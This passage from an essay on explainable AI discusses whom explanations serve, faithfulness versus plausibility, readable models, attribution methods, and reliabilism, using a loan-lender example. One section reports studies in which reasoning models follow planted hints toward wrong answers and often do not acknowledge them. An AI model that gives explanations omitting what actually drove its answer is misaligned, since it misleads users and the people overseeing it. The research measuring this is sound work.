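Nyrup and Robinson define a phenomenon *P* as explainable by an explainer *S* to an audience *A*, in a conversational context *C*, to the extent that *S* can convey information that enables *A* to draw the inferences about *P* needed for the purposes salient in *C*. The people discussing the matter set these purposes, and they may not include the audience. For example, if Mo's fridge breaks and he says that Jill understands fridges, he means that she could repair it, and whether he is right doesn't depend on whether she has any interest in repairing it.

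Nyrup and Robinson contrast their framework with Zednik's, which starts from what people in a role want to know. An applicant who is refused a loan may ask only how to get one next time. Legislators may think she should also be able to tell whether the lender discriminated against her, even if the possibility has not occurred to her. Nyrup and Robinson see this as a disagreement about what she should be able to do, and they want people to argue about it openly instead of hiding it in a dispute over what "explainable" means. Their framework does not determine which side is right.

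They also point out that more information is not always the remedy. The lender could instead simplify its model or train its staff. Information doesn't help people who cannot connect it to anything they know. For example, they may learn that a traffic model predicts congestion at a junction from pixels scattered across several camera feeds, but be unable to make sense of those pixels. If the pixels all show a car park on the other side of the city, people know what the model is using but still not why it matters.

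Users can also want less explanation than developers expect, or a different kind. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians using it did not care what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

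Kasirzadeh objects that Zednik's framework matches methods to what people need to know but leaves out the social and ethical values by which they judge an explanation. She also objects that its list of roles omits ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists, whom she calls "normativity thinkers". Her own framework connects stakeholders, values and reasons, where the reasons are six kinds of explanation. Three concern the features of a particular case: correlations, causes or counterfactuals, and comparisons with similar cases. The other three concern the system's design: its training data, the way it represents people as measurable features, and the mathematics of what it optimises.

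Kasirzadeh's most useful addition is design explanations, because an attribution only divides a score among four inputs. It doesn't show who chose those inputs or how the lender defined repayment. If the developers counted anyone who was ever a month late as a failure, the network would learn to treat people with irregular wages who always paid in the end as bad risks. Kasirzadeh cites a healthcare allocation system that harmed Black patients because it measured the benefit of care by predicted costs, a choice nobody would discover by looking at one patient's features.

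Her treatment of values is less convincing. Kasirzadeh says that if Nora was rejected because of her gender, citing her gender is not a good explanation, even if it is true and Nora understands it. But it seems better to call it a good explanation of a bad decision. Nora would have every reason to reject the employer's grounds, and the explanation would give her what she needed to challenge them. An account that mentioned only her short time in previous jobs might sound more acceptable but help her much less.

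### Conflicts of interest

Preece and colleagues regard the concerns of the different communities as broadly compatible, while Martens and colleagues describe them as partly competing. Martens and colleagues' examples from banking support their view. If a bank tells a rejected customer that an income above $3,000 would have been enough, it also reveals its threshold, which it may regard as a trade secret. If a card company explains that it flagged a payment because the amount was round, or because the payment came from abroad soon after a purchase at home, fraudsters can avoid round sums and split their transfers.

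The lender faces the same problem with its 35% counterfactual. One applicant pays off part of her debt and becomes more likely to repay, while another moves his debts to a relative for a month and passes without becoming less risky. The lender could reduce this conflict by basing its decisions on facts that are hard to fake, but honest applicants may find those facts harder to change too.

Explanations can also reveal private information about people who never asked for one. Martens and colleagues imagine a hospital technician who repeatedly requests explanations of one patient's diagnosis, combines them with publicly known facts, and works out that the patient is a colleague with a high-risk genetic condition. If a lender explained a refusal by describing a similar applicant who got the loan, someone in a small town might recognise that applicant as a neighbour.

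Another conflict arises because one decision can have many true explanations. A bank could tell a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for less, without telling her that she would also have got it if she were a man. The explanation would be accurate, but she could not discover the omission from her own case, and the bank would have an obvious reason to hide it.

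A passenger in a self-driving car and a pedestrian outside it may never see the same explanation. The passenger wants to know why the car braked and when she might have to take over. A pedestrian at a crossing wants to know, within about a second and without reading a screen, whether the car has detected him and will stop. They may also want the car to behave differently, since braking at every doubtful shape is safer for him but unpleasant for her. After an accident, the manufacturer has its own interests. Martens and colleagues describe a manufacturer whose explanation blames poor roads and human error, which both contributed, but omits the car's delayed braking.

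The people who build and deploy a system usually decide which explanations anyone gets. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, an essay by Jessica Newman, describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Most used them internally, mainly so that engineers could check their models for obvious mistakes. The participants said that explanations for end users raised privacy risks and were hard to produce well in real time. The participants were also unsure what the explanations were for.

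### Which demands deserve to be met

A person may want an explanation, or benefit from one, without anyone owing it to them. Some wishes have no moral claim, such as a car owner's wish for a vehicle that favours his survival whatever the harm to others. Nor does a bank's wish to hide its use of gender in credit scoring, especially as many countries prohibit that use.

One moral argument comes from medical ethics, which commonly appeals to four principles: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, and distribute benefits and harms justly. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes a proposal by Luciano Floridi and colleagues to add a fifth principle for AI, "explicability". Critics reply that, at least in medicine, the other four already cover what explicability requires.

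The dispute affects what the lender owes the applicant. If the critics are right, her claim to an explanation depends on how much autonomy, justice or protection from harm it would bring her, and the claim weakens if something else would secure these more easily. If explicability is a principle in its own right, the lender may owe her an explanation even when it would change nothing. The argument that explanation is a means to other goals fits the critics' view better.

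The law also recognises only some interests. Zednik argues that an applicant's personal data belong to her, while the data structures and processes that handle them belong to the company, so she may ask which facts counted in the decision but not how the system represents them. Ownership alone does not determine what a company must explain, because it may still have to show a court or regulator that a process it owns does not discriminate.

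Some of these conflicts are easier to resolve if different people receive different information. The lender could give the applicant a counterfactual about her own case and let the regulator examine the network in confidence. Zednik suggests that an expert witness could protect a layperson's rights in court when only specialists can follow an explanation. The applicant would then have to rely on the expert, as people do with medical evidence, and she would need some assurance that the expert does not work for the lender.

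The five groups do not obviously include the public as a whole. *Why explainable AI needs such a thing as Society* (2022), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, argues that developers, expert users and affected individuals are not naturally concerned with collective interests. It proposes that explanations should also be given to a "public advocate", such as a campaign group or a professional body. This advocate would need to know how a system works in general as well as how it decides individual cases.

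The main argument is that effects too small for individuals to contest can add up to serious harm to society. Nobody would bother to contest a single recommendation on a social network, but HIIG cites reporting that Facebook's recommendation tool contributed to the growth of extremist groups. Similarly, an applicant who loses 0.04 because of her postcode is only slightly worse off and is unlikely to notice. If the same reduction affects a whole district for ten years, fewer of its people buy homes or start businesses.

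Such advocates would have more expertise and bargaining power than one applicant. But the public doesn't elect campaign groups, and a medical association, one of HIIG's examples, represents doctors, whose interests can differ from patients' interests. A regulator has a public mandate, though it may lack staff or face political pressure. It seems sensible to give independent organisations access to explanations without assuming that any of them represents the public as a whole.

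### What a duty to explain must specify

In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The statement, which Nyrup and Robinson quote, does not say whom the explanation must satisfy. The diversity of stakeholders suggests an argument against duties of this form:

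1. Whether a system is explainable depends on the person and the purpose.
2. People can follow or enforce a duty only if it settles what would count as fulfilling it.
3. A bare duty to make systems explainable specifies neither the person nor the purpose.
4. So a bare duty is incomplete.

Such a duty may still be useful, since legislators often state a general aim and leave regulators to fill in the details. But until someone fills them in, the lender can choose who gets the explanation. It could give its own data scientists excellent attributions, call the network explainable and send applicants nothing. The study of 20 organisations suggests that many would do something similar even without bad intentions. A more complete duty might require the lender to tell every refused applicant, in plain language, which realistic changes would have led to approval.

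Some needs may be common to everyone, and a general duty to explain AI systems could at least require meeting those. Brookings compares the goals of explainability in engineering, deployment and governance. It finds one goal in all three, which is assurance that the system is effective and appropriate for its task. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, connects the roles in the European Union's AI Act to six properties of explanations. It treats faithfulness as essential for everyone, because an explanation that misrepresents the model is useless at best and may do harm.

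This reply is partly right. A law can forbid unfaithful explanations without specifying their audience, and even Páez wants a simplified model to be as faithful as possible and open about its limits. But stakeholders share few requirements. Krutský and colleagues say that a decision subject also needs an explanation that is intuitive and suggests what to do, whereas a deployer who checks the system against expert knowledge needs one that is stable and verifiable. They add that an explanation can be verifiable without being intuitive.

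Official principles also don't specify who an explanation is for. *The Right to Explanation in AI* lists four from the American standards agency NIST: a system should give reasons for its decisions, the intended recipient should understand them, they should accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion, and they should make its limits clear. The second principle applies to every system, but nobody can check whether a system meets it without knowing who the intended recipient is.

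Preece and colleagues propose a compromise in which one explanation has three layers and each stakeholder opens the ones they need. The first layer, traceability, connects the output to the model's internal states. The second, justification, relates inputs to outputs in meaningful terms. The third, assurance, gives people reason to be confident that the system does the right thing in general. In their example, a wildlife monitoring system labels an image "gorilla". The first layer maps the pixels that mattered, the second describes the gorilla features at those places, and the third gives further examples to show that the system does not label humans as gorillas.

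For the lender, the first layer might identify the units that add a penalty for missed payments combined with heavy debts. The second could contain the four shares and the 35% counterfactual, and the third could compare scores across districts. The main advantage is that the layers are linked, so a regulator with access to all three might notice that the lender had given the applicant a convenient explanation and left out a more important one.

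The proposal is a sketch, and Preece and colleagues did not test it on any of their four communities. It assumes that developers can trace a decision through the network's internal states, which may be only partly possible. The third layer in their example consists of test results, so much of the assurance may come from testing the system rather than explaining it. Preece and colleagues also warn that detail can overwhelm people, and an applicant given the whole file might be worse off than one given a single sentence.

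Layers make it easier to give different people the information they need, but they do not resolve conflicts over who may see it. The lender would not want applicants to see the first layer, and past borrowers would not want strangers to find their records in the second. Someone has to set the rules of access, and if the lender does, it can still withhold the evidence about postcode from residents of the affected districts.

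## Whether an explanation is true of the system

An explanation can reach the right person in a form they can use and still be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the system reached its output, from plausibility, the degree to which people find it convincing. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit refusal that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. Many applicants would accept that reason, since lenders do care about steady jobs. By contrast, LIME's finding that a classifier recognised atheism by the word "Posting" was faithful although it sounded absurd, and it revealed a real fault in the classifier.

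*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the two properties across language models, but urged caution because the sample was so small. Even if the correlation were strong, the loan officer could not use it to identify which of today's explanations is false.

Suppose the attributions for applicants in the affected districts wrongly gave the postcode a share of zero and moved its 0.04 to the debt ratio. The regulator would conclude that the network treats all districts alike. The developers would adjust how it handles debt and leave the postcode effect in place, and an applicant might pay off debts that had barely hurt her application. Any of them could still get a good result. For instance, the regulator would be right to certify the network if it happened to be fair, but similar false attributions would have led the regulator to certify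 an unfair network too. A false explanation can therefore serve safety, reliability or fairness only by luck. It can satisfy customers as well as a true one, though, which gives a lender some motive not to check whether its explanations are true.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin holds that post hoc explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". The argument runs roughly as follows:

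1. A post hoc explanation is a second model that approximates the original.
2. If it matched the original perfectly, it would be the original, and nobody would need the black box.
3. So wherever people still need the black box, the explanation is wrong somewhere.
4. People can't tell where it is wrong, so they cannot trust the explanation, or a black box that they know only through it.
5. A readable model is its own explanation, and is usually about as accurate.
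6. So high-stakes decisions should use readable models.

Rudin illustrates the fourth premise with an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time. If the lender used the explanation model to write to 1,000 refused applicants, about 100 would receive a false reason, and no one could tell from the letters which reasons were false.

A model can match another's outputs without matching its calculations, which complicates the second premise. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the tool for predicting re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation can therefore be wrong about either the system's outputs or how the system calculates them,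 which makes the third premise more plausible.

The first premise fits LIME better than it fits counterfactuals. The lender can run the network to check that the refused applicant would have scored 0.81 with a debt ratio of 35%, so this claim is not an approximation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that defenders of counterfactuals make this point, but replies that a method must still select a few counterfactuals from many. The selection can mislead even if every counterfactual in it is true.

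### Simplifications that still inform

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that an explanation model can be wrong somewhere without being useless. Fleisher gives the opposing argument in its most defensible form, which has three premises. Explanation models compute a different function from the original model, they represent it imperfectly, and anything with both faults probably gives no significant understanding. The argument concludes that explanation models give none. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because successful scientific models have both faults.

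The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature on the false assumption that its molecules don't interact. A more complicated equation accounts for the interactions, but the simple law is roughly right within known limits, and a student can learn from it that interactions hardly matter there. Scientists call a deliberate distortion like this an idealization. Fleisher lists three signs of one and finds them all in LIME. First, an idealization makes the model simple enough to grasp. Second, it shows what makes no difference, as when LIME greys out the parts of a picture that did not affect the label. Third, it focuses on the pattern people care about, as when LIME uses only small changes to a loan application, not huge ones that no borrower could make.

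This defeats the claim that post hoc explanations are worthless in principle. It gives much less support to any particular explanation, since a convenient falsehood can also be simple and leave things out. Fleisher says the three signs are only defeasible evidence and that the model must also predict well. Fleisher also concedes that explanation methods often disagree and can be manipulated, so successful uses may be rare at present.

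Sullivan wants a way to tell good idealizations from deceptive ones, and contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It therefore put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped. Sullivan proposes two tests, among others, for an explanation *e* of a black box *b*:

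$$\text{Map: } b(x) = e(x) \text{ for every input } x$$

$$\text{Elimination: } b(X - Y) = b(X) \text{ for every } Y \subset I_e$$

The first requires the same outputs everywhere. In the second, *X* is the full set of inputs and *I<sub>e</sub>* is the set that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any of the inputs in *I<sub>e</sub>* must not change the black box's decision.

The lender's three-rule summary, which leaves out postcode, shows how the second test works. Replacing the refused applicant's postcode with an average one raises her score from 0.74 to about 0.75, and the lender still refuses her, so the omission is harmless in her case. For the applicant from the affected district, the same change raises the score from 0.78 to 0.82 and turns the refusal into an approval, so the summary leaves out the fact that decided the case.

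Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied the elimination test, but judged that LIME and SHAP were at risk of failing it, partly because other researchers had built models whose most important input both methods missed. A lender whose model has four inputs could run the test on every refusal in seconds, but with thousands of inputs there would be too many combinations to remove, and the lender could test only a sample of them.

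### What a readable model costs

If readable models were always as accurate as black boxes, the lender would have little reason to accept even a good idealization. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) explains why readable models should often be that accurate. Repayment is noisy, since two borrowers with identical records can behave differently and no model can predict the difference. This noise leaves many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The larger that set of models, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) lists loan decisions among the areas where this happens.

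The argument does not extend to every use of AI. Rudin points out that a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so there is little noise to limit what a complicated model can learn. This is why very large neural networks dominate in vision and language.

Comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin, provided the readable model is a good one. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six kinds of model on 40 datasets and measured them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one. On the 24 real-world datasets, the best black box averaged 0.9094. An explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs, averaged 0.9080. Two compact models trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points across all 40 datasets.

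Pratama and Tseng's (2026) credit study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, seems to point the other way. Using 32,581 loan applications, they found an AUC of 0.954 for a combination of five complex models, against 0.866 for logistic regression. Among 6,517 test applications, logistic regression would have turned away 570 people who repaid, a serious harm to honest borrowers, while the combination would have turned away only 40. But Rudin regards purely linear models as too simple for most problems, because risk rarely rises or falls in a straight line with a factor such as age. Pratama and Tseng did not report results for a boosting machine or an optimised decision tree, so their figures show how much accuracy a poor readable model loses, but not whether a better one would lose as much.

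There is also no single readable method that a lender can adopt without testing alternatives. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks, such as predicting default. A lender would have to try several on its own data. Because the accuracy gap between readable methods and black boxes can be small, it should do so before justifying a black box by its accuracy.

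### When two methods disagree

Suppose the lender keeps its network and runs LIME as well as SHAP on the refused applicant:

| Input | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Debt ratio | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Income | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Postcode | −0.01 | −0.02 |

SHAP ranks missed payments first and LIME ranks the debt ratio first, but neither calculation necessarily contains a mistake. LIME gives little weight to variants far from the real case, and a variant with a clean payment record may count as far away. LIME's penalty for complexity can then shrink the share it assigns to missed payments. SHAP averages over combinations that include other applicants' details, no matter how far those combinations are from the real case.

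No answer key exists for such cases. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose consistency as the best available substitute. Their first criterion, explanatory robustness, applies to different methods with the same goal. The methods should agree about the same case, and should not agree about cases that differ:

$$d\big(X(z_i), \phi(\hat{X}(z_i))\big) < \varepsilon$$

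$$d'(z_i, z_j) > \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i), \phi(\hat{X}(z_j))\big) > \eta$$

Here *z* is a case, meaning an input together with its output. *X* and *X̂* are the explanations from the two methods, and *φ* converts *X̂* into a form comparable with *X*. The distance between explanations is *d*, and the distance between cases is *d′*. The thresholds *ε*, *γ* and *η* depend on the context. The second condition guards against methods that agree only because they give every case the same explanation.

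For the refused applicant, let *φ* rank the inputs by size, and let *d* be the share of pairs that the two methods put in opposite orders. The four inputs make six pairs, and the methods reverse two of them (missed payments with debt ratio, and income with postcode), so *d* is 0.33. With a tolerance of 0.2, the explanation is not robust. But if *d* measured only whether both methods ranked the same two inputs highest, it would be zero and the explanation would pass. The stricter measure suits a letter that names the main reason for refusal, but the looser one may be enough for a loan officer who will check both facts anyway.

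Agreement could still be a fluke, so Schuster and Boge first require each method to be consistent with itself. They call this explanation method robustness:

$$d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i), X(z_j)\big) < \delta$$

$$d'(z_i, z_j) > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i), X(z_j)\big) > \delta'$$

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and different cases should get different ones. LIME would fail the first condition if it gave opposite feature rankings for two applicants with nearly identical details and scores. Very different applicants may sometimes deserve the same explanation, so Schuster and Boge also offer a weaker version of the second condition, which requires only that this be improbable. Parallel definitions compare whole models instead of single cases.

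Researchers had used such checks informally for years, most famously on saliency maps. In one early test, maps from trained networks looked very similar to maps from untrained networks filled with random numbers, so the maps could reveal little about what the trained networks had learned. In another, adding a constant to the input data changed the maps but not the predictions. Rudin showed nearly identical maps for why a picture might contain a Siberian husky and why the same picture might contain a flute.

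Schuster and Boge acknowledge that failing the criteria counts against an explanation more clearly than passing them counts in its favour. Methods that share a blind spot will agree on the same wrong explanation. Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that a decision almost never has a unique explanation, and that methods differ in what they take an explanation to be. For example, LIME describes the model's behaviour near one case, while a method called integrated gradients explains an input only relative to a chosen reference point. Whether disagreement counts against an explanation therefore depends largely on what counts as "the same goal".

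A narrower question can have a checkable answer. If the applicant asks which single change would have raised her score more, the lender can run the network once with each change. Her score is 0.83 with an ordinary payment record and 0.81 with a debt ratio of 35%, so the missed payments mattered more in that sense, and SHAP's ranking was correct.

### What tests of attribution methods have found

Researchers have no true attribution to compare an explanation with, so they use several kinds of measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) groups these into faithfulness to the model, stability when inputs change, and agreement with annotations, and also covers whether the measures themselves are valid. If the annotations record what people think should matter, agreement with them is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

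On credit data, SHAP and LIME agree more on which inputs matter than on their order. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME shared only six top features with SHAP on a German credit dataset. Pratama and Tseng found that the two methods shared eight of their top ten features. The rank correlation among those eight was 0.43, where 1 means an identical order, but with so few features it could be due to chance. The feature LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP.

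*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) applied SHAP to different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The rankings of the strongest and weakest variables were stable across models, while the others varied considerably. The main reason given to an applicant could therefore change when the lender retrains its network, even if nothing about the applicant has changed. This does not make SHAP unfaithful, since different models may rely on different inputs.

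A more direct test of faithfulness is to intervene on a system and see whether the attributions predict what happens. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 116 features inside a language model, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can change. SHAP's estimates of importance were better than chance but far from accurate. Their correlations with the measured effects were 0.26 and 0.28 in the experiment's two arms, one using a linear model and the other a small neural network. SHAP did not significantly predict whether a feature pushed the output up or down. In the linear arm, the model's own weights predicted direction with a correlation of 0.41, so the information was available. Attributions to the four inputs of a loan model might be more accurate, but the result is a reason not to assume that a method with good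 mathematical properties describes causes.

Even an attribution that is faithful to the model can mislead people about the decision. In Pratama and Tseng's combined model, a record of previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs because the loan's internal grade, which is partly based on credit history, had absorbed its effect. A refusal letter based on these attributions would describe the model accurately, but it would omit the old default, so the applicant would not learn why her grade was poor.

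### The reasons that language models give

Few applicants could read a table of attributions, so some developers ask a language model to turn one into prose. Pratama and Tseng built such a system and checked one of its explanations. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount, and the credit model put the risk of default at 94%. The explanation omitted the size of the loan, which made by far the largest contribution, and listed the applicant's age, income and business purpose as raising the risk when the attributions showed all three lowering it. One case cannot establish a failure rate, and the language model was very small by 2026 standards. But software could have caught these errors by checking that the text included the largest factor, included only factors from the language model's instructions and got their directions right.

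No such check is available when a language model makes the decision itself and then explains it, because there are no attributions to compare the explanation with. Researchers instead plant an influence and check whether the model's explanation reports it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Young gave them 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer, for 41,832 runs in all. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the suggested answer.

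This happened 10,276 times. Another language model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. The chain of thought acknowledged using a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, following the professor 53.9% of the time, and following the model's own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time.

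These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second procedure, which looked for key phrases before using a panel of judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same cases, and Young did not check either procedure against human labels. Chen and colleagues, whose design Young adapted, had reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such influences significantly more often than other language models do. There is therefore no single rate of faithfulness, but under every method models fail to mention the hint in a substantial share of cases. A chain of thought that does mention it may still be wrong about the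 rest of the model's reasoning.

The user often sees only the final answer, which leaves out more than the chain of thought does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for references to the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model. The hint appeared in both the chain of thought and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the chain of thought in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. A keyword search cannot distinguish admitting reliance on a hint from mentioning it in passing, so the 32.4% and 55.4% figures may overstate how often models admitted relying on it.

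Suppose the lender's language model recommended refusing a loan because a note in the file said that a senior manager disliked the application, but its explanation mentioned only missed payments and debt. If the same pattern held for loans, the loan officer would usually find no mention of such a note in the recommendation. She would have a better chance of finding one if the lender kept the model's chain of thought. To learn whether the note had changed the outcome, she could remove it and run the application again.

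## Reliability and whether it can be shown without an explanation

True explanations of opaque systems are hard to get and to check, so several philosophers propose doing without them. People usually need a system to give correct outputs, and they may be able to establish that it does by testing it and examining how its developers built it. If that works, an easier method serves at least one goal as well as explanation does, and a hospital or lender could responsibly use a system that nobody understands.

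### Tendencies, track records and test scores

Reliability is a system's tendency to give correct outputs over a stated range of cases. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, stresses that this tendency is more than a track record, because it includes how the system would handle other cases. Suppose the lender's network has approved 40 people and all 40 have repaid. If the local economy was booming and almost every borrower repaid, a rule that approved everyone would have the same record but would fail in the next recession. A well-built network may also be highly reliable before it has scored anyone.

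A test score measures how often a system was right on one sample, and it is evidence of reliability only for cases like those in the sample. Durán cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to the local clinicians' best judgment. Disagreement with local doctors does not prove that the system was wrong, but Durán plausibly concludes that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. Assessing a claim of reliability therefore requires knowing which cases it covers.

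### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already accepts opacity of this kind, because doctors prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) connects London's argument to evidence-based medicine, which ranks kinds of evidence by how well they guard against bias. Expert opinion is at the bottom and randomised controlled trials are near or at the top. Researchers in these trials assign treatment at random, so that age, severity of illness and other factors tend to balance between groups. Knowledge of biological mechanisms counts only as indirect evidence that a treatment works.

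Grote's summary and the passages that Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, quotes from London suggest this argument:

1. Doctors may use a treatment they do not understand if good trials show that it helps patients.
2. Medicine often lacks knowledge of the underlying causes, and machine learning finds associations, so causal explanations of a model's output will often mislead.
3. Less accurate models leave more patients with missed diseases or unnecessary tests.
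4. So hospitals should judge AI systems by the same standards as other treatments, and should not sacrifice accuracy for explainability.

The third premise matters only where explainability reduces accuracy, so the argument is stronger for medical images than for loan records, where a readable model may be almost as accurate as a black box.

London also wants trials to measure patient outcomes, not just the accuracy of a model's predictions. A model might detect tumours very accurately and still help nobody if doctors would have found the same tumours anyway.

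Koskinen objected that scientists who use an opaque AI classifier have no guarantee that it considered all and only the relevant features of its input. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human experts offer no such guarantee either, since irrelevant features can influence them unconsciously, yet scientists can reasonably trust them. This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty. But people have long experience of where human judgment fails, and that experience may be a poor guide to where a network will fail. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway, an error few people would have thought to test for.

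*Justifiability and AI* (2026) defends a similar position by separating the reasons that led to a decision from the reasons that count in favour of it. To explain the applicant's 0.74, the lender would need to know what caused the network to produce it, but to justify refusing her, it would need only good grounds, such as evidence that people with missed payments and heavy debts often default. On this view, people can trust a justifiable model that nobody can explain. But a lender could often find respectable grounds for a refusal that really depended on the applicant's postcode.

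### Computational reliabilism

London's argument is about the evidence medicine should require. Computational reliabilism is a more general theory of when someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output. It draws on Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, a woman with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a tree ahead even if she knows nothing about how eyes work.

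Durán sets out two competing definitions, in which *S* is a person and *o* is an algorithm's output:

1. Transparency: *S* is justified in believing *o* just in case someone shows, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached *o*, and *S* has reasons to believe that this was the path.
2. Computational reliabilism: *S* is justified in believing *o* if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated *o*. A reliable system produces true outputs most of the time, and to achieve this its developers must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in line with a range of reliability indicators.

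Durán uses "true" loosely, to include outputs that are scientifically valid or represent the world well enough for the purpose.

The second definition does not require *S* to know that the system is reliable. The loan officer could therefore be justified in believing a score without any evidence of the network's quality. This may be acceptable as a theory of justified belief, but a regulator deciding whether to permit the network needs to know whether it is reliable. The indicators are meant to provide that evidence without revealing the algorithm's inner workings, and Durán divides them into three types.

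Technical performance includes data collection, testing and the treatment of errors. If a system predicts how a disease will progress, for instance, researchers can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Durán also cites an unreliable system, the radiotherapy machine Therac-25, which gave patients overdoses after its makers failed to test the software thoroughly. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent harm from a software fault.

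Computer-based scientific practice concerns how well a system incorporates expertise and established knowledge. BenevolentAI, for example, searched a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs and identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Researchers had more reason to take this suggestion seriously than if the system had only found a correlation in patient records.

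The social construction of reliability covers the debate through which a scientific community accepts or rejects a result. After BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib, Favalli warned that the drug could weaken the body's antiviral defences and harm some patients, especially those with poor immunity. The researchers who had used the system largely accepted the warning, and later laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug.

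The lender could provide all three types of evidence. It could test its network on past borrowers, ask experienced credit analysts whether the inputs and the definition of default make sense, and let outside auditors publish their criticisms. None of this would require tracing how the network arrived at 0.74.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also argue that transparency cannot do what its supporters want. A post hoc explanation method is itself an algorithm and may misrepresent the opaque one, so people need a reason to believe it. If that reason has to be an explanation of the method, people need a reason to believe that explanation too.

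This regress is less serious because people can test *P* instead of explaining it, for example with Sullivan's elimination test, which removes the inputs that *P* treats as irrelevant. A reliabilist should welcome such a test because it justifies belief in an explanation by showing that the method behind it is reliable. Readable models need no *P*, so the regress does not affect them. Durán and Jongsma themselves suggest adding transparency to the list of reliability indicators. At one point they call it necessary but insufficient for establishing reliability, which conflicts with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

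They caution that a justified belief does not by itself justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and say that they were putting safety first.

### A classifier for "criminal" faces

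Durán's main example of an accurate but unreliable system is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from ID photographs. They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted. The network had an AUC of 0.9540. Durán describes this as classifying faces correctly about 95% of the time, but AUC measures how well the network ranks the photographs, not how many it labels correctly.

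To check that the network had not just memorised its examples, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about as good as guessing. This suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime.

Durán argues that Wu and Zhang had no justification on this basis for believing that anyone was a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and their network was disconnected from everything that psychologists and social scientists know about criminality. The network did well on some technical indicators but had no support from the scientific and social ones. Durán adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy by selecting data and adjusting a network's settings.

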